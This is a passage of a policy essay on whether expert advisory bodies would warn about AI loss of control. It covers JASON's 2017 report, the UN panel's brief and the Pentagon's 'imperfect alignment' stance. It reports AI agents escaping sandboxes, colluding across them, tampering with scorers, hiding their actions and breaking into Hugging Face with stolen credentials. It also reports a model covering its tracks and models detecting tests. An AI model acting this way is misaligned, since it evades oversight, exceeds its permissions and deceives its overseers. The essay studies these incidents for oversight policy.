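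Reyes had put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides in the lawsuit how to prepare their requests for a judgment without a trial. The former inspectors general could still win back pay, which would make the dismissals more expensive but wouldn't restart any of their work.

### What the Supreme Court changed

In a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in June 2026 that Congress could not require the president to have good cause for dismissing the commission's members. The commission regulates business. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority saw it as using executive power because it issues binding rules, decides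 cases and sues companies. The majority held that people who use that power must answer to the president, and that the president must therefore be free to dismiss them.

The inspector-general law never required good cause for removal, so this ruling did not strike it down. The president's lawyers can now argue more confidently that even having to wait 30 days and explain a removal interferes with his power. A reasonable reply is that a president who has to give notice can still dismiss anyone he likes. Congress probably can no longer solve the problem of 2025 by requiring good cause to remove an inspector general, at least not without a serious fight in court.

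A scientific panel might be in a better position here because it has less power. The majority described carrying out a law against private parties as executive power, and a panel that only writes reports does not do that. Congress could therefore try giving its members fixed terms and letting them be dismissed only for misconduct. The courts might not accept this, because the justices declined to define the limits of executive power and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection for some expert bodies. If Congress also let the panel subpoena AI companies, as the Pentagon's inspector general can, the panel would look more like an agency using executive power, and its members' protection would be harder to defend.

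Career staff may have firmer protection than the people who lead them. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026), a district judge in New York, ruled in October 2026 that the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, was unlawful. She had lost her job in a brief email citing the president's constitutional powers. Under the law that covers her and millions of other employees, an agency must have a cause related to "the efficiency of the service", give notice and let the employee respond. Furman reinstated her retroactively and awarded back pay up to the day in December 2025 when she took another job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

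Other authorities disagree with him. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals sided with the Justice Department against two dismissed immigration judges, finding that not even Congress could restrict the president's removal power. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported that a full appeals court would hear their case in the autumn, and a law professor it interviewed expected the Supreme Court to decide the question eventually.

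If Furman's view prevails, an engineer who runs a shutdown test for an inspector general will be harder to dismiss than the inspector general. Outside members of an advisory board would probably have neither the engineer's protection against dismissal nor the inspector general's 30 days' notice. Most of them have another job, though, which may make it easier to deliver bad news.

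## When expert bodies could raise AI loss of control, did they?

Secure jobs and legal powers don't help if advisers see little danger. In 2016 the Pentagon asked JASON whether people could be sure of controlling advanced AI. JASON replied that methods for checking AI agents were immature, but also that claims of existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. A United Nations panel chose to write about loss of control in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. No US defence or intelligence advisory board appears to have published an unrequested warning on the subject, although one could have written one in secret.

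### What the Pentagon asked JASON

The office of Stephen Welby, then assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering, requested JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which includes the office's instructions in an appendix. The office wanted to build "robust, versatile agents" that could cope with the disorder of the real world, and thought this would require a science of general intelligence. Three of its four questions were about how far that science had progressed.

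The fourth question concerned a 2015 open letter on AI, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Welby's office asked whether people could verify AI agents, with enough "built-in security and control", to be sure the agents would do what people wanted. An ordinary sponsor thus asked a question close to the one a self-tasked panel would ask about loss of control.

JASON's members heard 17 briefings in June and July 2016, from Google, the National Science Foundation, military research offices and several universities. One speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who now warns publicly about losing control of AI. All the briefings were unclassified, and the members heard nothing about AI systems the Pentagon was developing, so their clearances made no difference to the report.

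JASON argued that machines would need long-term goals of their own to pose an existential threat, which meant AGI. The great advances since 2010 had come from deep learning, in which large neural networks learn particular tasks from huge sets of examples. JASON thought these advances "may impact AGI only modestly" and saw no sign of a matching revolution in general intelligence. Weapons with some autonomy followed complicated rules, and JASON considered them "not even a small step" towards a machine that set its own goals. It therefore saw the warnings about existential threats as concerning a small, slow-moving research field, and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest.

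JASON was much less reassuring on the fourth question. It called the verification of AI agents "immature" and suggested that the Pentagon help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline.

### How the advice reads now

The weak step in the argument was the claim that deep learning would contribute little to general AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on large language models, which are deep neural networks. They planned, divided up work and kept up an unauthorised effort for days, pursuing an aim their developers had not assigned. Nine and a half years earlier, JASON had quoted with approval another expert panel's view that nobody was likely to develop machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals" in the near future.

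This doesn't prove Hawking right, since OpenAI stopped its agents and experts still disagree about whether AI could end human life. JASON's report described AI research as it stood in 2016 and noted that each new success moved the boundary between AI and AGI. But a busy official could have read it as permission to ignore the subject.

JASON's engineering advice has held up better. It warned that deep networks fail in ways that people have very little intuition for, and that the Pentagon's testers would have to "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior". An office that took this seriously would have been better prepared for an agent that attacked its own test. But the line about existential threats attracted attention at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, singled it out in its February newsletter, which also quoted the World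 Economic Forum's recent view that it was prudent to consider how an AGI might become a serious threat (MIRI, 2017).

Some people inside government were more open to the idea than JASON was. The White House science office held a workshop on AI safety and control in June 2016, the month JASON's briefings began. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) recounts that the office then recommended research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The office works for the president, while JASON picks its own members, so JASON's independence didn't make it quicker to see the problem.

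JASON's usual scepticism may have played a part. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a selection of unclassified studies, includes one from 2008 on whether an adversary could exploit high-frequency gravitational waves. JASON found the proposed uses "fundamentally wrong" and concluded that there could be no security threat. Such scepticism saves the government a lot of money when done well, but it also works against warnings about technology nobody has built yet, and in 2016 there was no capable AI agent for the members to test.

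### The question JASON chose in 2020

JASON has chosen its own question at least once since the climate work of 1977. In August 2020 it issued a study on how universities could restart laboratory research during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most neighbouring entries on the Federation of American Scientists' list name an agency that requested the work, but JASON "charged itself" with this one. The study's number, JSR-20-NS1, differs in form from the others that year, and "NS" may stand for "no sponsor". The list has no information on who paid for the members' time.

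JASON has no fund for self-chosen work, and section 222 did not change that, but its members can still write a modest paper from published evidence if they care enough about the subject. In 2020 they picked a problem that was closing laboratories at their own universities. This suggests that members who were free to choose would study loss of control only if enough of them were already worried about it. The 2017 report gives little reason to think they were.

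### The break-in at Hugging Face

By the summer of 2026, expert bodies had a specific case to investigate. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.

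The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. They found a way to communicate between sandboxes, shared discoveries and split up the work. Some interfered with the scoring, and others explored ways to hide what they had done. They also exploited a security flaw to reach the internet, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*.

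Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers, so it was a plausible place to find the answers to a test. The agents got in with stolen or compromised credentials and were inside the company's production systems for roughly two and a half days, between 11 and 13 July. No human directed the individual steps. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July.

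Russell has no doubt that this was a loss of control, and points out that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The July incident is harder to classify by the UN panel's definition, under which people have lost control when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI contained the agents once it noticed them, so it had not permanently lost the ability to stop them. But that ability was of little use for about a week after the break-in began, because OpenAI apparently didn't know the agents needed to be stopped.

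### What the UN panel concluded

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. The brief's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, traces the problem to May, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests began getting round restrictions. The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and wider research.

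The panel mainly inferred that the agents had not simply made mistakes. It distinguished misalignment from ordinary errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or skill. Better training in computer security would help a weak agent that types the wrong command while trying to break into a practice server. But if a stronger agent looks for the answer key instead, the same training makes it better at finding the key. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's conclusion that greater skill can "strengthen the unwanted behavior".

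Part of the evidence for this came from reasoning the agents wrote before acting, in which they identified some of their actions as unauthorised. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reports that, according to the logs, the agents took those actions anyway and tried to hide them. The panel linked such behaviour to two known problems in training: reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself.

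Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that an AI system had the wrong goal, enough skill to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Researchers had long feared this combination, and in his view it had now occurred outside a laboratory. Ordinary security failures were partly responsible for the environment. The panel found weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated its network, handled credentials, monitored the agents and responded to them.

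The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and did not predict that one would happen. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the press release for the brief, added that this uncertainty was no evidence that AI would stay controllable. The panel also found that stopping these agents gave no assurance about more capable ones. It made no recommendations but described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. The press release is more alarming in tone than the brief, and declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

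### Did the panel choose the subject?

The UN panel's mandate allowed it to raise AI loss of control. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must produce an annual report and may also write briefs on issues of concern "as it deems necessary", on topics its members choose. A UN secretariat supports the members but does not direct their scientific work, and the UN has no right to review or approve the findings. The members therefore control both the question and the release of the answer, which sponsors control at the Pentagon.

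They have no comparable power over information. The panel wrote about Hugging Face using what the companies and METR had already made available, and it would have had much less to say if OpenAI had kept quiet. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour and announced a system for reporting others, which will help, but the company still decides which cases outsiders hear about. The panel is also limited to AI outside the military, so its members can't examine the Pentagon's agents. JASON's members have the clearances to do so but usually need an agency to ask them.

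The UN describes the panel as an "early-warning system", but this brief came ten weeks after the break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported something similar on 4 August. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos model used fake accounts resembling real people to get into a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to cover its tracks. According to Anadolu, the institute said it had never seen such risks appear so clearly "without specific prompting, in the real-world". The institute could report seven weeks before the panel because it was describing its own tests and didn't have to wait for anyone else's investigation.

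The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, which first met in March 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents began to misbehave, and so had hardly any chance to warn anyone. Still, the institute's access to the models seems to have mattered more for speed than the panel's freedom to choose its subject did.

### Who or what was at fault?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to both the panel's choice of case and its explanation. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces the rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. In their view, the panel presented a familiar failure of security and oversight as a technical mystery, and ordinary liability law would already be enough reason to act,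 without relying on disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

Tucker and colleagues also think the panel took the agents' text too literally. They argue that a language model produces text that is plausible given its training and input, so a written reason does not reveal a motive. The panel wrote, for instance, that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. The panel had said it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" is hard to read that way.

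They are right about that sentence, but the panel's main finding doesn't depend on it. The agents got into another company's systems and interfered with a scorer, however one interprets the text they produced while doing so. OpenAI can also be at fault for running the test badly even if its training made the agents misaligned.

The practical disagreement is about how to prevent the next incident. If impossible tasks and a leaky sandbox caused the behaviour, OpenAI can fix both. If training has given the agents a general tendency to cheat, they will cheat in a well-designed test too. Researchers could check by giving the same agents tasks they can complete, in a sealed environment, with an answer key left where they could find it. If the agents still tried to use it, the badly designed tasks would be a much weaker explanation.

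Other incidents from 2026 suggest a pattern but don't establish its cause. Anthropic found that its Claude models had escaped test environments three times, and a Meta model breached another company's systems. But these all happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers had directed the models to carry out attacks. Two other cases are more interesting because they happened outside such tests. An Australian man's agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a Pilates class and cancelled another customer's place. In the other case, which OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that its own training might be responsible.

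The objection to the choice of case is harder for the panel to answer. Bengio was already well known for warning about AI when he became co-chair, and a panel that chooses its own subject will always face the kind of suspicion raised by Weinberg's candid remarks about the 1966 nuclear study. A sceptic can reasonably ask whether the panel would have published a brief on an agent that obeyed every instruction.

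### Europe's qualified alert

The UN panel can publish a warning but can't start an official procedure. In the European Union, a scientific panel of independent experts can start one under Article 90 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, without a request from any company or government.

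To issue an alert, the panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete and identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU or meets the legal test for "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties for its developer. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons and give a point of contact at the company. The panel may include information it has gathered on its own initiative. The Act leaves the procedure for issuing alerts to a separate regulation by the Commission.

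After informing a board of representatives from the member states, the Commission may use its powers to investigate. Those powers include demanding documents from the company, testing the model and, if the risk is serious enough, requiring the company to restrict or withdraw it. But the word in Article 90 is "may", so the Commission could also do nothing. Even so, an alert provides a route to a legal investigation of a company, which advice from most Pentagon boards does not.

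The Hugging Face incident shows a limit to this power. One of the models involved was unreleased, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an alert about that model was outside the panel's authority. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the panel, like its UN counterpart, would be the wrong body to examine a Pentagon AI agent.

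Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so the panel could have sent one about OpenAI's agents without the public knowing. The absence of a public alert doesn't show that its members were unconcerned.

### What cleared bodies may have written in secret

This uncertainty is much greater for American boards that handle secrets. Their lack of a published warning has at least three possible explanations: nobody studied the question; a board studied it and, like JASON in 2017, saw little danger; or a board wrote a serious warning that remains classified. The Defense Science Board's restricted briefing on generative AI could fit the second or third explanation, and might fit the first if the panel kept to its assigned topics.

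JASON's public record is little help, because the Federation of American Scientists lists only some of JASON's unclassified reports and the list ends in January 2022. It includes two titles about AI, the 2017 report and a study of AI in health care from later that year, both done for agencies. Anything JASON has written about the newer AI agents would be too recent to appear.

The government can later classify a report that was originally unclassified. The list includes a 2018 JASON study of satellite performance for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. The study was originally unclassified, though for official use only. The government classified it after someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

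An outsider can learn little from JASON's public silence, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that JASON has written a warning about loss of control since 2022, and that half of such warnings would be secret. If the outsider searches and finds no public warning, the chance that a secret one exists is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%. But a study of the Pentagon's own AI agents would be much more likely to be secret. If nine out of ten such warnings were classified, the same search would lower the estimate only from 20% to about 18%.

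Members of the defence committees don't have to guess, because their staff could look for a study of AI in the yearly summary that section 222 requires and ask to read the study.

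## Would sponsors tolerate an unrequested warning about misaligned AI?

Some sponsors would probably tolerate an unrequested warning, especially if it came privately and concerned a programme that another office ran. JASON lost its Pentagon contract in 2002 and 2019, but there is no sign that an unrequested study was the reason either time. Sponsors have also kept hiring JASON after it helped to end their projects. But advisers have felt pressure when they opposed something their sponsor badly wanted, and the Pentagon declared in January 2026 that moving too slowly on AI was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". A panel that warned about misaligned AI would be questioning that written judgment.

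### The quarrel over three members in 2002

In late 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which then held JASON's contract, told the group to admit three people it had chosen. Two were Silicon Valley executives and the third was an engineer, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract*. JASON refused because it picks its own members and thought these three did not meet its standards. DARPA officials complained that the group was too focused on physics and cancelled the contract.

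DARPA could stop JASON work that other agencies were paying for. Those agencies' money also passed through DARPA's contract, as Finkbeiner explains. Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* puts JASON's yearly income at $1.5 million from the Pentagon and $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies, so the Pentagon supplied only 40% of the money.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2002) suggested that DARPA and JASON had different ideas of what JASON was. DARPA seems to have thought it was hiring a contractor, while JASON's members saw themselves as reviewers. An agency can reasonably specify the skills it needs from a contractor, but it doesn't normally pick the members of a panel that reviews scientific work, because it could pick people who would approve of everything.

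The New York Times and National Public Radio (NPR) reported the dispute in March 2002. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reports that Representative Rush Holt then wrote to senior House members, warning that a decision was needed by 1 April for JASON to hold its spring meeting. Inside the Pentagon, the defense secretary's office asked the research office above DARPA whether JASON was worth keeping, and the research office thought it was. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reported that the two sides were close to a deal by mid-April. JASON had its new contract in June.

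JASON kept control of its membership, but many members remained resentful. Some feared that the Pentagon's attitude would put other scientists off advising it.

None of these accounts connects the three nominations to a report that DARPA disliked. DARPA may have hoped that different members would give it more agreeable advice, or it may just have wanted people who knew the computer industry. Either way, the dispute was over who would write JASON's future reports.

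### The contract that lapsed in 2019

The break in 2019 is harder to explain. JASON's contract, under which any agency could order a study, was due to expire on 31 March. The Pentagon had spent four months running a competition for the next contract, but on 28 March it cancelled the competition and offered to buy a single study. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, quotes an official who could describe these steps in detail but did not know the reason for them. The research office, then under Michael Griffin, refused to discuss the matter.

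Pentagon spokesperson Heather Babb said that the department now needed only one study and that the change made "the most economic sense", according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The saving can't have been large. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, published by the government waste monitor POGO, puts JASON's cost at about $7 million a year, or about 0.001% of the Pentagon's $700 billion budget. Other agencies presumably paid some of that, so the Pentagon would have saved even less.

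Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, speculated that JASON's disagreements with government policy had contributed to the Pentagon's decision to end its contract. JASON's chair, Russell Hemley, declined to blame politics, but he may have been cautious because the group was looking for a new sponsor. One member told POGO that it was "a very delicate time". Still, neither Aftergood nor POGO names a report that had angered the Pentagon. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reports that the department had not ruled out using the group again, which makes it less likely that officials were punishing JASON for its advice.

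The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, rescued JASON by offering it an eight-month contract on 25 April. JASON was already studying cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium for the agency. Aftergood (2019), in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, reported that a group of lawmakers from both parties and both chambers protested a week later. That December, Congress gave JASON some legal protection in section 222.

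The Pentagon was slow to take JASON back. It requested no money for the group for fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million for overhead, according to FAS. The next long-term contract, announced in March 2021, allowed up to $47 million of work, but HigherGov lists it under the Pentagon's acquisition office, not the research office that had dropped JASON. By March 2026 the research office was paying for JASON again, through an order listed by HigherGov worth up to $7 million.

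In both 2002 and 2019, one office controlled the contract that every other sponsor used. If JASON angers the office that controls this contract, it can lose all its work, including studies for agencies that are happy with it. Although most of JASON's reports are secret, news coverage of how the Pentagon treated the group probably helped it survive both times, as did its supporters in Congress.

### What would the sponsor object to?

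A sponsor might resent an unrequested warning because the advisers chose the subject, because of what they found, or because other people heard about it. Advisers can choose the subject with some tact and limit the publicity, but they can't do much about the finding without being dishonest.

There is little evidence that sponsors retaliate against an advisory body just for choosing its own subject. JASON's members chose their own in 1966, 1977 and 2020, and the accounts of those studies mention no retaliation. The 2020 study was risky because the Pentagon had tried to drop the group less than a year and a half earlier, yet the Pentagon signed the new contract about seven months after the study. But that study was about reopening university laboratories and did not threaten any Pentagon programme.

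Unwelcome findings seem to cause more friction. For *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards*, Riddle (2026) interviewed Juan Meza, an applied mathematician who has served on several federal committees. Years ago, one of those committees advised against a large investment in supercomputers that Department of Energy leaders wanted. Meza said the committee felt "a lot of pressure" over the decision and the department did not receive the report well. He didn't say who had chosen the question, but the pressure was about the committee's advice. The Pentagon's leaders have staked much more on AI than the Energy Department had on those computers, so a panel that questioned their plans should expect at least as much pressure.

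Sponsors can nevertheless keep advisers whose work helped to defeat one of their projects. A JASON study for the Energy Department helped to defeat the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new nuclear weapon that President George W. Bush's administration wanted, yet the same department rescued JASON in 2019. The dispute over the warhead was old by then, but NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, was promoting another expensive plan, to modernise America's nuclear weapons. It was also paying JASON to study how plutonium ages, which could affect how many new weapon parts the country needs. NNSA still wanted JASON's answer, although that answer might have been awkward for the agency.

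The effect of publicity is harder to judge, because the sponsor usually decides whether anyone else reads a JASON report. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture was refusing to release an unclassified JASON study on estimating crop production, citing a legal exemption for advice that officials use in making decisions. A defence agency could probably withhold a report about AI agents at least as easily.

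This control makes it safer for officials to ask for frank advice. An official who receives a critical report in private can fix the fault, cancel the project or shelve the report before the press learns of it. An unrequested warning that also went to Congress would remove that protection. Including Congress is meant to stop the sponsor from burying the warning, but it is probably also what the sponsor would resent most.

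### Whose programme is it?

Officials sometimes have good reasons to pay for blunt advice. Sponsors gave Finkbeiner the hypothetical example of an agency director whose favourite technology doesn't work. His own science board doesn't want to say so and recommends further research. The director suspects that the board is being polite, so he asks JASON. A blunt answer saves him from spending more money on something that will fail.

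Peter Zimmerman, formerly a senior arms-control official at the State Department, said he paid JASON $20,000 to review a proposed "hafnium bomb", whose backers promised the power of a small atomic bomb in something the size of a hand grenade. JASON found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the programme. Zimmerman estimated that the review saved at least tens of millions of dollars.

The finding presumably did Zimmerman no harm, because developing bombs was not his job. Likewise, the Pentagon research office that ended the rail gun programme cancelled a weapon meant for the Army. These few stories come from JASON's sponsors and admirers. They suggest that officials most welcome blunt advice about a programme when they oversee it, or will have to rely on it, but don't run it themselves.

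For AI, such an official might be a commander who has to use an agent that another office bought. If the agent ignores an order to stop during an operation, she will have to answer for the result, so she has a strong reason to want a warning beforehand. The under secretary for research and the chief digital officer have more to lose from that warning, because they are responsible for spreading AI through the department.

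### Warnings that leave no trace

The public record probably makes sponsors look less tolerant than they are. When an agency cancels a contract, scientists complain, reporters write about it and members of Congress send letters. An official who reads a secret warning and quietly changes a plan attracts no such attention. Most of JASON's work is classified, so there may be many such cases.

A sponsor who disliked a report could also punish its advisers without outsiders noticing, by no longer sending them questions. Advisers who feared this might leave a warning out of their next report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the silence comes from sponsors accepting warnings and how much from advisers withholding them.

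A sponsor can also tolerate a warning by ignoring it. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, an astrophysicist who served on a NASA advisory committee, told Riddle that the agency had not always listened to the committee's members. They still thought it important to put their advice on record. They worried that NASA was not keeping its promises to foreign partners on a mission to detect gravitational waves, and they would have pressed the point if NASA had not closed the committee early in President Trump's second term.

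The administration was closing committees of every sort, so this was not necessarily punishment. The White House called them "redundant, unnecessary or ineffective", and NASA said it had merged several of its committees into one. Riddle (2026) reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that hundreds of experts had lost their advisory posts since Trump took office. Like the inspectors general and the Pentagon's boards, these advisers could lose their positions without offending anyone.

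### The Pentagon and "imperfect alignment"

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The most direct reply is *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank.

In its sentence, the Pentagon treats misalignment as a risk but judges another risk to be greater. Advisers could treat this judgment as open to new evidence and show that, for a particular agent, the risk of misalignment was larger than officials had assumed. But an official could also use the sentence to end the discussion by answering that the department knew about the risk and had accepted it.

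A lot depends on what "alignment" means, and the strategy does not define it. CNAS found a definition in the lexicon of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, where the term covers whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". CNAS uses a narrower meaning, which is whether a system pursues the objectives that people intended. Under the Pentagon's definition, a chatbot with an irritating tone and an agent that copies itself to another machine to avoid shutdown are both imperfectly aligned. A sensible commander might accept the chatbot's flaw to save a month, but not the agent's.

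CNAS agrees with the Pentagon that urgency is appropriate, and argues that trust will increasingly limit how much the military can do with AI. Until recently, the systems were not good enough for the hardest work. As they improve, officials will want to give them more data, links to command systems and access to the open internet. Each of these makes a system more useful, but also more dangerous if it has the wrong goal.

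CNAS warns, as the UN panel later did, that greater capability can make a misaligned system worse. A targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things may just find them more efficiently. The fault can also stay hidden in testing. In one experiment CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge.

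Some newer models also detect that they are being tested. In certain alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. In March 2026, CNAS acknowledged that many such experiments are contrived and that researchers had seen worse behaviour in experiments than in ordinary use. The break-in at Hugging Face four months later makes the second point less reassuring, although the break-in also began with a test.

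CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military settings than in civilian ones. War produces situations that were not in a system's training, and adversaries will deliberately create more of them. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but the military needs systems that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help to use force. Training a model to deceive only when it has permission is harder than training it to always be honest.

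Most of CNAS's recommendations would not require the Pentagon to stop using AI. Testers could act as a misaligned model, with access to email or code, and see whether the safeguards caught them. The department could buy from at least two independent developers, so that a fault in one company's models did not affect everything. It could also give outside experts security clearances in advance and keep them on call for a crisis.

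An advisory panel could learn from this approach, because the Pentagon is more likely to listen to people who show it how to use AI safely than to people who tell it to slow down. But if the panel found that no safeguard worked, it would have to recommend keeping the agent off the network, and it could not honestly present that as a way to move faster.

### What national security professionals think

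The best evidence of what individual officials believe, which Pentagon strategy does not reveal, is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and nearly half of that group had served in the Pentagon.

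The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. On the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 32% leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% wanted a balance. A sizeable minority therefore shared the Pentagon's preference for speed.

The survey's most alarming result is based on few people's answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, and to say how much risk society should accept. Of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they thought acceptable. That is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers.

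The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. The institute recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn may have attracted people with a particular interest in the risks. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, supported the survey. But the answers came in before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, so they were not a reaction to that news.

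The survey asked a smaller group of 42 people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. A self-tasked panel might ask a very similar question. None of the respondents was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. That last answer is a good argument for testing particular systems.

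Even a sympathetic official might not know what to do with the results. Some respondents wrote that the government had no framework for turning a warning sign of lost control into a decision. The survey's summary presents this as respondents' clear view, but in the detailed findings it comes from a minority of those who chose to comment. It still fits the earlier evidence that no agency is clearly responsible for the subject.

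The survey did not cover how officials would treat an unrequested report, and people can say things in a confidential survey that they would not say at work. A retired general risks little by estimating a 33% chance of losing control, but a programme manager who privately agrees with him may still dread a report that her own agent failed. One respondent described the military's tolerance for "programmatic failure" as "almost zero".

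### What the White House does about AI risk

For most of 2026 the White House focused mainly on speeding up AI. Trump's executive orders prioritized removing barriers to its use, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. In a June memorandum, Trump directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to get the newest AI models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster.

The Super Intelligence Force is hard to reconcile with Trump's dismissals of AI risk as a hoax, because an administration that thought the danger entirely imaginary would have little reason to collect incident reports from AI companies. By early December the group was about halfway through its work, so it was too early to know whether it would act on what it heard.

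It is also easier for the government to ask companies to report their failures than to invite advisers to look for its own. The White House can blame OpenAI if the company's agents escape again, but if a Pentagon agent ignores its operators, Emil Michael, one of the force's leaders, will be among those who must explain it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a discouraging example for anyone planning to raise objections. Contract talks broke down in early 2026 over the use of Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. CNAS attributes the confrontation partly to different views on how to handle reliability and alignment. According to the headline of a March CNBC article that CNAS cites, Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic's Claude would "pollute" the defence supply chain. Anthropic was a supplier trying to restrict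 how the Pentagon used its product, which is a much more direct challenge than an advisory board's report. Still, members of the advisory board Michael sponsors could reasonably wonder how he would respond to them.

Congress may be a better audience. After the Hugging Face break-in, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee also approved language that would bar AI from making decisions to launch nuclear weapons, though it left out a related proposal on nuclear targeting. Lawmakers have less reason to resent a warning because they don't run the programmes it might delay.

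### Which warnings would get a hearing?

The way an official receives a warning probably depends on whether it threatens his own programme and who else will read it. Applied to AI, that gives rough predictions for four possible warnings:

| Warning | First reader | Secrecy | Cost to the reader's programme | Likely reception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's agents could escape a test and reach government networks | The Super Intelligence Force or Congress | Mostly public evidence | None | Good |
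| An agent ignored stop orders in a test | The commander who will rely on it | Private and classified | A repair or a short delay | Fairly good, though outsiders may never hear of it |
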